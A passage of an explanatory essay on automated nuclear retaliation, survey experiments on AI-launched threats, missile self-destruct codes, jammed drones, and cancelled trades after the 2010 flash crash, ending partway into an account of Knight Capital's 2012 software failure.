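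Perimeter could not make the United States yield until the Americans knew about it. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) recalls the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because its builders have kept it secret. However, the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin claim in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019, republished by Air University) that the United States learned of Perimeter and then signalled that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If so, Perimeter did make the United States yield, but they do not say when this happened.

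Perimeter may have been more useful for reassuring its owners. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning and can wait to see whether the attack is real. If Perimeter worked this way, its owners gave up some control over the final step of retaliation so that leaders could use their judgement earlier, when a warning came in.

The United States solved the same problem differently. According to Blair, it gave military commanders authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on US soil. Missile crews must also send their equipment a stand-down order every six hours. If they don't, the equipment checks for a launch command from an airborne command post, but according to The War Zone, it cannot fire anything without a valid code from outside. Both countries prepared for the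 loss of their leaders mainly by passing the decision to other people.

### An experiment with automated threats

No government is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

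The surveys compared two versions of this threat. In one, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, he announced that Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and said whether they would support British participation in such an attack.

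| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39 percent either way |
| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

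In the 2023 survey, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about the ordinary threat. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to harm Russia's interests by making Britons feel more threatened and more supportive of military spending and British nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect of this kind, perhaps because any nuclear threat already produced strong reactions.

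In the first survey, Schwartz and Horowitz stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the second survey because a real system might well include an override. The effect on belief remained, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The possibility of an override might weaken the threat, but the evidence for this is thin because the second result pointed in the same direction as the first and chance could account for the difference.

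There were too few members of parliament (MPs) to split into groups, so each read both versions in random order. They were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, although they did not think a launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when the decision lay with a computer, which nobody can reason with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. In either case the threat became more effective without becoming more credible, whereas in Schelling's argument a threat becomes more effective because it is more credible.

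The answers about accidents raise another difficulty. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying makes the target safer. Suppose people put the chance of a nuclear strike at 40 percent if NATO intervenes and at 5 percent if it stays out, so that staying out lowers the risk by 35 points. If automation adds 12 points to the risk of intervening and 13 points to the risk of staying out, staying out lowers the risk by only 34. The increases in the 2023 survey were about this size, yet opposition to intervening grew. Respondents may have been reacting to a general fear of the machine rather than to a stronger link between intervening and being punished. Schwartz and Horowitz think the fear of accidents may help the state making the threat, because it makes escalation seem more likely, whatever the cause.

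### From a survey to a real crisis

The experiments left out the hardest part of making an automated threat, which is proving that the system is on. Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would have to work this out for itself, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) that this would be extremely difficult. A state is unlikely to share the source code of its launch system, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, states also have a reason to pretend that their launch systems are automated.

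Suppose people who doubt that the system exists treat the threat as an ordinary one. If they think there is a one-in-four chance that the system is on, the gain in credibility would shrink from 12.3 points to roughly 3. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even partial belief could make a government hesitate. They suggest that a state could demonstrate the system in a test, or announce it publicly so that its leader would lose face if the claim proved false. The claim might also be more believable from a ruler who is losing a war or is known to distrust his own generals.

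The surveys also measured opinions, and respondents faced no consequences for their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which elites generally responded much as the public did. But most MPs are not nuclear experts, and in a real crisis ministers would have secret intelligence, military advice and allies to consult. They could also respond in ways the surveys did not offer, such as automating their own forces, and if both sides did that, neither could back down.

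Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". The MPs' estimate of 39 percent for the ordinary threat shows that a threat can be quite believable with a human in charge. A leader considering automation would have to weigh a modest gain in credibility against the chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

### Should retaliation be automatic?

The main public argument for automation in the United States is about defence. Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched one about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave only six minutes. The attack might also destroy the communications the president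 needs to give the order to respond.

They considered three other responses. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, but would have to accept many American deaths before retaliating. It could attack first when it had intelligence of an imminent strike, which they thought contrary to American values. Or it could place its own fast weapons near its rivals, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack and choose among responses the president had already approved. They admitted that AI was "no panacea" and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, as it can a board game. *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019), a follow-up article, described the interest in their proposal as mostly critical.

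Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only remind the president of those choices. In automatic mode, it would match an incoming attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary about the switch.

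This design would save time, and it would still work if an enemy killed the president or cut the lines of communication. Telling the adversary about it would add a yielding advantage. The president could presumably switch back to manual mode while the crisis lasted, so people would lose control only during an attack. This option need not weaken deterrence much, since an attacker could hardly count on the president switching the system off in the few minutes before the missiles landed.

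People usually reply with the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when an early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction, partly because, as The New Atlantis notes, the system showed so few missiles. If he had passed on the warning, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation. The Soviet Union still deployed Perimeter within two years, according to a book extract in Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*.

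Petrov's case is a stronger argument against some kinds of automation than others. Perimeter was meant to wait for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, and the false alarm of 1983 involved neither. The system in the American proposal would respond to signs of incoming weapons before they landed, and the 1983 alarm was a false signal of that kind. Waiting for an explosion avoids that error but gives up the speed that Lowther and McGiffin want.

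Lowther and McGiffin propose guarding against false alarms by having several algorithms of different designs assess the same data. If the algorithms disagreed, a human would step in. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each of three algorithms wrongly reports an attack once in a thousand tests, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a billion tests. If they share a flaw, that could rise to once in a thousand. A shared flaw is a serious possibility because, as Horowitz points out, there is no large record of real attacks, so developers would have to train such algorithms on simulated ones.

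An enemy or a third party could also hack the system, either to start a war or to prevent retaliation. Automation protects against an enemy who kills the leadership or cuts its communications, but it makes the sensors and software more tempting targets. Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* also reports critics' view that algorithms cannot weigh the ethics of a launch and leave less time for reason to prevail.

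Keeping a human in the system is not a complete safeguard either. The next officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine, as American missile defence operators did in Iraq in 2003. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. Supporters of some automation reply that faster detection could give leaders more time to think, as long as people still make the decision.

### Pledges to keep humans in control

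Several nuclear powers have promised not to automate the decision to launch. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites the paper as evidence of their position on AI. In a nuclear policy review published that October, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

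In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for a human in the loop. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still described the understanding between Washington and Beijing as informal. They called for a legally binding agreement among more nuclear powers, with each signatory writing the commitment into its own law. Russia, which built Perimeter and may still operate it, has made no comparable pledge.

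Nobody has found a good way to verify these promises. Schwartz and Horowitz think checking compliance with a ban would be extremely challenging, if not impossible. Proving that human control remains is probably as hard as proving that it has gone. A treaty would still make automating more politically damaging, especially for a state that wanted to announce its system to frighten a rival. It would do less to stop a state that wanted automatic retaliation only as secret insurance.

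The pledges may also be easy to make because leaders do not want to delegate this decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that Biden and Xi agreed not to do something neither would have considered. Authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up such power, and in China one man holds the authority to launch. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of them about nuclear decisions.

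The surveys offer some support for the first step of the erosion argument, that a party can gain by removing human control. But other countries have not copied the Soviet Union, which counts against the argument. Lowther and McGiffin, who want the United States to build an automated system for commanding nuclear weapons, wrote in 2019 that the Soviet Union was the only country that had pursued one. Another country could have a secret system, but a rival would not yield to a system it did not know about.

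A nuclear state can also keep human control without being displaced by a state that gives it up. If its submarines can survive an attack and retaliate, it can deter that attack without an automatic trigger. Horowitz therefore expects states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that they could retaliate. Automation is most tempting to a state that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a first strike, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter. Better sensors and faster conventional weapons could put more states in that position, even if none of them had wanted to automate before.

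## Missiles and drones whose recall link can be attacked

The United States has promised to keep humans in the loop for nuclear decisions, but nobody can recall one of its nuclear missiles after launch. The usual explanation is that a radio channel that lets the owner stop a weapon might let an enemy stop it too, so a weapon without one is harder to defeat.

An enemy can jam the link by drowning the owner's signal in radio noise, or imitate the owner and send a false command. The harm that jamming does depends on how the weapon behaves when it receives no signal. A missile with a self-destruct receiver would carry on to its target, so jamming only prevents the owner from calling it off, and the owner mainly has to fear false commands. A drone that a pilot steers by radio needs a steady signal to reach its target, so jamming defeats the attack and the owner has to fear it as well as false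 commands.

### Why only test missiles can self-destruct

When the United States tests a missile, a safety officer on the ground can blow it up if it strays off course. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) mentions a test of the submarine-launched Trident II in which the officer came within seconds of destroying the missile.

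The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to put the same device on armed missiles. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, SAC was concerned that "the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in midflight" (quoted in Allen and Levin 2024, *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, IEEE Spectrum).

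An enemy who could destroy every missile in flight could attack first and then cancel the retaliation, and the victim might not discover the weakness until it was too late. Destroying only one missile would hardly change the course of a nuclear war.

The Air Force and the Navy were still making this argument in February 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990). Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted the Pentagon to overrule them. He replied that a country trying to build a missile shield over the world could surely work out a secure link to its own missiles. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist and arms control consultant, was more cautious and thought it might be time to find out whether anyone could build such a device without compromising the missiles' security.

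Aviation Week's *CHEAP MISSILE DEFENSE* reports that Nunn, after leaving the Senate, continued to argue that destruct devices on American and Russian missiles would be the quickest and cheapest missile defence, at least against accidental launches. But the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) noted that there was still no way to abort a missile launched by mistake, and Allen and Levin found the same eight years later.

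### How Frankel proposed to keep the enemy out

The United States already had a duty to try to stop an errant missile. An agreement on nuclear accidents that it signed with the Soviet Union in 1971 requires the owner of a weapon launched by accident or without authorisation to immediately make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that the United States had built nothing that could do this to a missile in flight. The clause requires an effort after an accident but does not explicitly require anyone to install the equipment beforehand. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and asked former senior officials, but found no sign that the government had ever formally studied the question.

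In Frankel's own proposal, satellites and sensors near the silos would report every launch. If a launch was unauthorised, those authorised to order launches would decide whether to destroy the missile, and satellites would relay the signal to destroy it. He calculated that a transmitter of about 12 watts would be enough, even for a satellite 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre sending 50 different codes, six times each, within ten minutes. Most of the cost would come from the satellites and from fitting receivers to the re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry the warheads.

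A land-based missile's engines burn for about five minutes, according to Allen and Levin, and the missile then coasts for another 20 to 25. Frankel thought that detecting a launch, checking whether it was authorised and sending the signal could easily take more than five minutes. He therefore expected to destroy most errant missiles while they coasted through space.

Simply disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might fire back, so Frankel wanted an explosion that country could observe. An ordinary explosive might not convince it, because the missile's owner could stage a blast that left the warhead intact. A very small nuclear explosion high above the Earth would give off X-rays that satellites could detect, proving that the weapon had been destroyed.

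Most of the proposal's security depends on the destruct code, a random string of 32 ones and zeros that the missile compares with a copy on board. Because each code is random, an enemy who intercepts one learns nothing about the next. If the owner instead encrypted the words "destroy the weapon", an intercepted message could help the enemy break the cipher.

There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. A computer could broadcast all of them within seconds, but Frankel's receiver would accept only a limited number of guesses. With 100 guesses, the chance of finding the right code is about one in 43 million. If each of 400 missiles had its own code and accepted 100 guesses, the chance of losing even one would be about one in 107,000.

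The owner would also replace the codes regularly, in case a spy had copied them. Each missile would generate a new code, encrypt it with a second random number, the key, that the missile and the control centre already held, and send the result to the centre. Suppose, for example, that the new code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The missile compares them digit by digit and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, which gives 010011. The control centre compares that number with the key in the same way and gets back 011010. An eavesdropper who has only 010011 learns nothing about the code, provided that nobody uses the same key twice.

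Frankel also suggested splitting each code between several centres, so that a spy in one of them could not use it. If two centres each held half of the 32 digits, a spy with one half would have only 65,536 possibilities left to try, and about a 1 in 655 chance of finding the code in 100 attempts. The centres can avoid this by disguising the code with a key, as above, and storing the key in one place and the disguised code in the other, so that neither is any use alone.

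Splitting the code can also make the system more reliable if only some of the pieces are needed to reconstruct it. Suppose there are three centres and any two can reconstruct the code. If a spy has an independent 5 percent chance of penetrating each centre, the risk that the spy gets the code falls from 5 percent with a single centre to 0.7 percent. If each centre also has an independent 10 percent chance of being out of contact in a crisis, the risk that the owner cannot send the code falls from 10 percent to 2.8 percent.

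None of this eliminates the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel's answer was a second signal, the disable code, which would switch off the missile's destruct receiver with no way to switch it back on remotely. The receiver would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to fight a nuclear war, they could send the disable code, even before the launch order, making a stolen destruct code useless.

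This commitment takes effect at a set time. The owner can undo a launch while an accident is the main danger, and gives up that power when enemy interference becomes the main danger. SAC's objection assumed that a missile must either always have a recall or never have one.

### What the design leaves unsolved

Frankel concluded that there was no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason to reject the idea on grounds of national security. That seems too confident. The disable code protects a missile only if the code arrives, and a surprise attack might cut the links between headquarters and the missile fields before anyone could send it. Surviving crews might then launch missiles whose destruct receivers were still on. An enemy who had stolen the destruct codes would be most likely to plan for that case.

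An attacker could also bypass the code by exploiting a flaw in the receiver or tampering with its chips in the factory. The chance of one in 43 million applies only to guessing the code. Borja (2020) quotes a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of the US Congress, which found that testers using fairly simple tools took control of new American weapon systems and went largely undetected. These were not destruct receivers, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a design that is secure on paper would stay secure in service.

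Allen and Levin are more optimistic, arguing that officials have long underestimated how well engineers can protect a missile's hardware and software. They propose a receive-only link, with codes and procedures the owner sets immediately before launch, so that an enemy who had seen the design would still not know them. They accept that this depends on secure chips, and point to the physical protections at the American laboratory that supplies most such chips for nuclear weapons.

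A country could limit the damage from a mistake by leaving some of its missiles without a recall. Allen and Levin want the recall device in Sentinel, the programme to replace about 400 land-based missiles. If only those missiles had it, an enemy who stole every code would still face the American submarines. In *The Author Responds*, von Hippel (2024) says that submarines at sea carry 1,000 warheads and regards these as a sufficient deterrent by themselves. On that view, the United States would lose very little security even if the recall for its land-based missiles failed completely.

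Some of the opposition to destruct devices had little to do with hackers. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they disliked the devices mainly because they would make weapons more complicated and less reliable. They objected even more to locks that prevent a launch without a code. Frankel thought this was because a destruct device, unlike a lock, would not interfere with a captain's decision to fire, and he hoped the Navy might accept it for that reason.

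The outcome was the reverse. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, set up a committee to review nuclear safeguards, including both devices. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), there is compelling evidence that the Pentagon later fitted coded locks to its missile submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997. The committee's study group also examined five options for destroying weapons after launch, labelled passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. Much of its report remains secret, and little is publicly known about its recommendations on these options.

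The Navy therefore gained a new safeguard before launch at about the time the government was considering one for after launch. A lock on a submarine gives the enemy no channel to attack during the missile's flight, although the crew might not receive the code. The security advantage of having no recall link is an argument against some forms of undo capacity but not others, because a military that cannot recall a weapon may still be able to withhold it.

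### Launching on a false warning

Von Hippel is more worried about a president who gives a valid order because of a false alarm than about a crew that fires a missile without permission. American plans allow land-based missiles to launch before incoming warheads can destroy them, which leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. Codes and locks do not prevent a launch ordered because of a false alarm, since the order is valid.

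Frankel's system could help if leaders discovered the error before sending the disable code and while the missiles were still in the air. He estimated that it would give them about 20 more minutes to assess the attack. He also concluded, contrary to the burned-bridges argument, that being able to turn back could strengthen a threat. An enemy may doubt that a president would launch on a warning alone, because the decision is hurried and final. If the president could change his mind after launch, he might be more willing to give the order, which would make the threat more believable.

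The same effect could make the world more dangerous. Frankel acknowledged that a leader might launch missiles to play chicken, intending to destroy them if the other side gave in, although he thought Cold War history made this unlikely. Even if the leader were cautious, the other side could see the missiles coming and might respond before the 20 minutes were over. A promise to destroy hundreds of missiles before they landed would also be much harder to believe than a warning about one. Von Hippel would avoid the problem by getting rid of the land-based missiles.

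Bombers give leaders more time. Under a Cold War procedure called positive control, SAC's bombers could take off on a warning and fly towards their targets, but they turned back unless they received a valid order to attack. This protected them from destruction on the ground without committing anyone to war. In 1990 the Pentagon promoted its new B-2 bomber partly by arguing that leaders could recall it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

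Bombers are also vulnerable to interference, because an enemy can stop an attack by blocking the order the crew must receive before attacking. SAC accepted that risk for its aircraft but rejected recall receivers for its missiles, where the risk was smaller because a missile that received no signal would have continued to its target. One reason may be that a bomber needs communications anyway and has a crew who can question a suspicious message. A missile needs no contact with the ground after launch, so a recall receiver would not help it reach its target and would give an enemy another way to interfere.

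### Drones that lose their pilots

Small attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine usually depend on a radio link to hit their targets. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into a vehicle, a position or a soldier. The pilot can also use the link to call off the attack, so jamming it removes both the drone's accuracy and the human veto.

The defender's jammer has an advantage because it is closer to the drone than the pilot's transmitter is. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 100 metres away, the jammer's signal is 10,000 times stronger at the drone. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The link is therefore weakest in the last few seconds, when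 the pilot most needs it. Pilots can switch frequencies or use relay drones, but defenders can adapt their jammers.

One solution is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. While the link still works, the pilot marks a target on the video. An onboard computer then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers to keep it in view. If a jammer cuts the link, the drone continues. Nobody can then call it off if the target turns out to be an ambulance, or correct it if the software starts following a different object.

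The period without a recall may be short. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 400 metres in 20 seconds, and a person has already chosen the target. The period is longer if the drone also navigates without contact, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images. If it also searches for targets, people may lose the veto before anyone has seen what it will attack.

The other solution is to replace the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread as it flies, which carries video and steering commands as pulses of light. Radio noise doesn't affect the link, and the enemy cannot find the pilot by tracing a radio signal. The pilot can see the target and steer away until the moment of impact. Armies have steered anti-tank missiles through trailing wires for decades.

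The cable also has drawbacks. Its reel adds weight, leaving less capacity for explosives or batteries, and the cable's length limits how far the drone can fly. The cable can catch on trees or break, especially when the drone turns sharply. An enemy may also be able to follow it back towards the pilot.

| | Effect of jamming | Can the pilot still call off the attack? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
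| Radio control only | The drone usually misses | Not once the link is lost | Depends on a weak signal near the target |
| Radio control with onboard guidance | The drone continues to the marked target | Not once the link is lost | May follow the wrong object |
| Fibre-optic control | None on the control link | Yes, while the cable holds | Weight, limited range and breakage |

An army choosing between these drones will probably care most about the cost per hit. If onboard guidance raises the price of a drone by 20 percent, it lowers that cost only if it raises the hit rate by more than 20 percent. The same calculation applies to fibre, except that some targets will be beyond the cable's reach. Hit rates depend on jammer density, weather, terrain and the pilot's skill, so a figure from a manufacturer's trial may be a poor guide to hit rates at the front.

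Jamming has therefore pushed drone builders both towards weapons that people cannot recall and towards a recall link that is much harder to attack. The second response counts against the claim that an insecure channel must lead to the loss of human control. But an army that buys fibre-optic drones because they hit more often keeps the pilot's veto only as a side effect, and might give it up if onboard guidance became cheaper or reached further.

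An army could also keep the veto without steering the drone remotely. Steering takes a steady stream of commands, but an order to stop needs to get through only once. A drone with onboard guidance could carry a receiver for a short coded stop signal like Frankel's, and continue unless it received one. Jamming might block the signal near the target, but it would not make the drone miss, and the enemy would need the code to turn the drone away. The army would keep nearly all the protection against jamming that onboard guidance provides, along with a chance of stopping a mistaken attack.

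## Automated trading and the cancelling of mistaken trades

A stop signal helps only if someone can send it in time. In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most share transactions. Computers on modern stock exchanges now place and withdraw orders within millionths of a second, and nobody approves each one. The advantage of speed can be measured in this field, and exchanges can still halt trading and cancel some trades afterwards.

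### Why being first pays

Suppose a trading firm has a standing offer to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01, and news arrives that makes each share worth £10.05. Until the firm withdraws its offer, anyone who accepts it gains £40. Many firms see the news at the same moment, but the exchange processes messages one at a time, so only the first to accept gets the £40. The firm that made the offer is also racing to cancel it before anyone accepts. Economists call profiting from outdated offers in this way latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it.

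The news is often a price change in another market. When the main American share index future moves in Chicago, offers in related funds and futures around the world are immediately out of date. To react sooner, trading firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges.

Ordinary market data leave out the losers of these races, because a failed attempt to trade changes nothing visible to other traders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained every message, including failed attempts, that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of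 a second). A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long.

The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But races made up 22 percent of trading in FTSE 100 shares, and six firms won 82 percent of them. Extrapolating from one exchange, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a total of about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

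Other markets seem to have similar races, but the evidence is less direct. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counted an average of 68 latency arbitrage opportunities per stock per day across 120 American stocks between 2010 and 2023. That figure comes from price movements, so it does not show how many firms raced for each opportunity. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats races as the leading explanation for orders that reach a Chicago futures exchange within microseconds of each other, but the exchange's public data do not include the failed attempts that would confirm it.

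*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two firms, A and B, compete for prizes worth 10 a day, and faster equipment costs 3. If they are equally fast, they share the prizes; if one is faster, it takes them all. The table shows each firm's earnings, with A's first.

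| | B stays slow | B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| A stays slow | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A buys speed | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

As long as the equipment costs less than half of the prizes, each firm does better by buying speed whatever the other does, so both buy it and end up with 2 instead of 5. If human approval slows a firm down, each firm has the same reason to drop it.

As with fast pricing algorithms, the winners gain by changing course sooner, not by being unable to turn back. A firm with an outdated offer needs a machine to undo its own earlier act in time. Aquilina and colleagues also note that electronic trading has, on the whole, made trading cheaper, so investors would have had reason to prefer it even without the races.

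An exchange could remove the advantage of speed by collecting orders for a short interval and then executing them together at a single price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading immediately by 17 percent. An interval of a tenth of a second would make a lead of a few microseconds worthless, but it would still be too short for people to approve each order, so ending the race for speed would not by itself bring back human approval.

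### The trades that exchanges cancelled in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010) is an early account given to Congress by the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. The Dow Jones index, already down 3.9 percent, lost another 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m., then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half.

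Some individual shares fell much further, including one that had opened above $40 and later traded at a penny. Firms that had to quote a price at all times but did not want to trade sometimes offered to buy at one cent as a placeholder. When other buyers withdrew, automatic orders to sell at any available price reached those placeholders. Schapiro thought that human involvement would probably have prevented such trades.

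After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price before 2:40. Their rules already let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but they chose the 60 percent threshold only after the crash. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, they cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities.

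The cut-off determined which trades were cancelled. If a share had been trading at $40, someone who sold it for $15 in the crash had the sale cancelled and got the share back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not and lost $23. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many trades at badly depressed prices stood.

Among the sellers, small investors probably benefited most from the cancellations. Themis Trading's *The Internalizers and The Flash Crash; Let’s Talk Real Villains* (2010), a critical commentary by a brokerage, quotes the official finding that small investors had placed the sell orders behind at least half of the cancelled share volume. Together, one large firm that handled small investors' orders and one large market maker (a firm that continually offers to buy and sell) took part in over half of that volume.

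The cancellations took away the buyers' cheap purchases and could have left some buyers with losses. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 shares at $10 and resold them at $38 a few minutes later, for a gain of $28,000. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the trader owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them back at $40. The gain becomes a loss of $2,000, although the trader had bought when hardly anyone else would.

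### Does the power to cancel make a crash worse?

A trader who foresees this outcome may decide not to buy. FOW reports that some firms' automated systems shut down during the crash, and traders had to decide whether to keep trading. They considered, among other things, the risk that exchanges would cancel only one side of their trades. If enough buyers stay away for that reason, prices fall further, and the power to cancel mistaken trades helps cause more of them.

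A simple example shows how this can happen. A share that traded at $40 has dropped to $30, and a trader thinks it equally likely to recover to $40 or fall to $24. Buying at $30 brings an average gain of $2. However, an exchange that can choose whether to cancel trades is much more likely to call $30 a mistake if the price recovers. Suppose it cancels the purchase with probability c if the price recovers and lets it stand if the price falls. The average gain is then 5(1 − c) − 3, or 2 − 5c, so the trader loses money on average if c is above 0.4.

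Regulators accepted the objection. In their report on the crash, parts of which Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints, they observed that uncertainty about which trades will stand can make firms less willing to trade. Their remedy was to fix the thresholds in advance. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) set these thresholds for sudden price moves:

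| What happened | Trades to cancel |
|---|---|
| 5 to 19 stocks affected | 10 percent or more from the reference price |
| 20 or more stocks affected | 30 percent or more from the reference price |
| Trading halt in a single stock | 10, 5 or 3 percent or more from the price that set off the halt, with the lower figures for more expensive shares |

The reference price is usually the last price before the disruption. In a crash affecting 20 or more stocks, a trader who pays $30 for a share that had been at $40 has bought at only 25 percent below the reference price, so the purchase will stand and the average gain of $2 is secure. But exchanges will cancel any purchase at $28 or less, whatever happens next, so traders have little reason to buy at those prices and almost none will.

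Firms that commented on the rules found other weaknesses. In the largest events, officials could still choose the reference price and the period under review, so traders could not be certain which trades would be cancelled. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, warned that someone could deliberately cause a mistaken trade in one more stock to move an event from the 10 percent threshold to the 30 percent one. The SEC replied that it would pursue manipulation and review the thresholds during the trial period.

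Four firms wanted exchanges to adjust the price of a mistaken trade instead of cancelling it. The trader who bought at $10 and resold at $38 would then pay more for the shares but would still have owned them when reselling, and so would not owe shares afterward. The SEC said it would keep looking for better methods but approved the thresholds without waiting for them.

Fixing a threshold is a commitment in Schelling's sense, because exchanges bind themselves not to cancel trades within it, and buyers can rely on that. This trust advantage does not require every trade to be final, since traders only need to know in advance which trades will stand. But the exchanges also have to keep to the rule when someone has a strong reason to ask for an exception. Two years later, a large broker's mistake tested whether they would.

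### How Knight lost $460 million

Knight Capital was an American broker that took part in about 10 percent of all trading in the country's listed shares. In 2012 it was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The programme was partly an attempt to take business from Knight, according to Gandel (2012), in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*. To let its customers take part, Knight had to change its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong:

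1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was full. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
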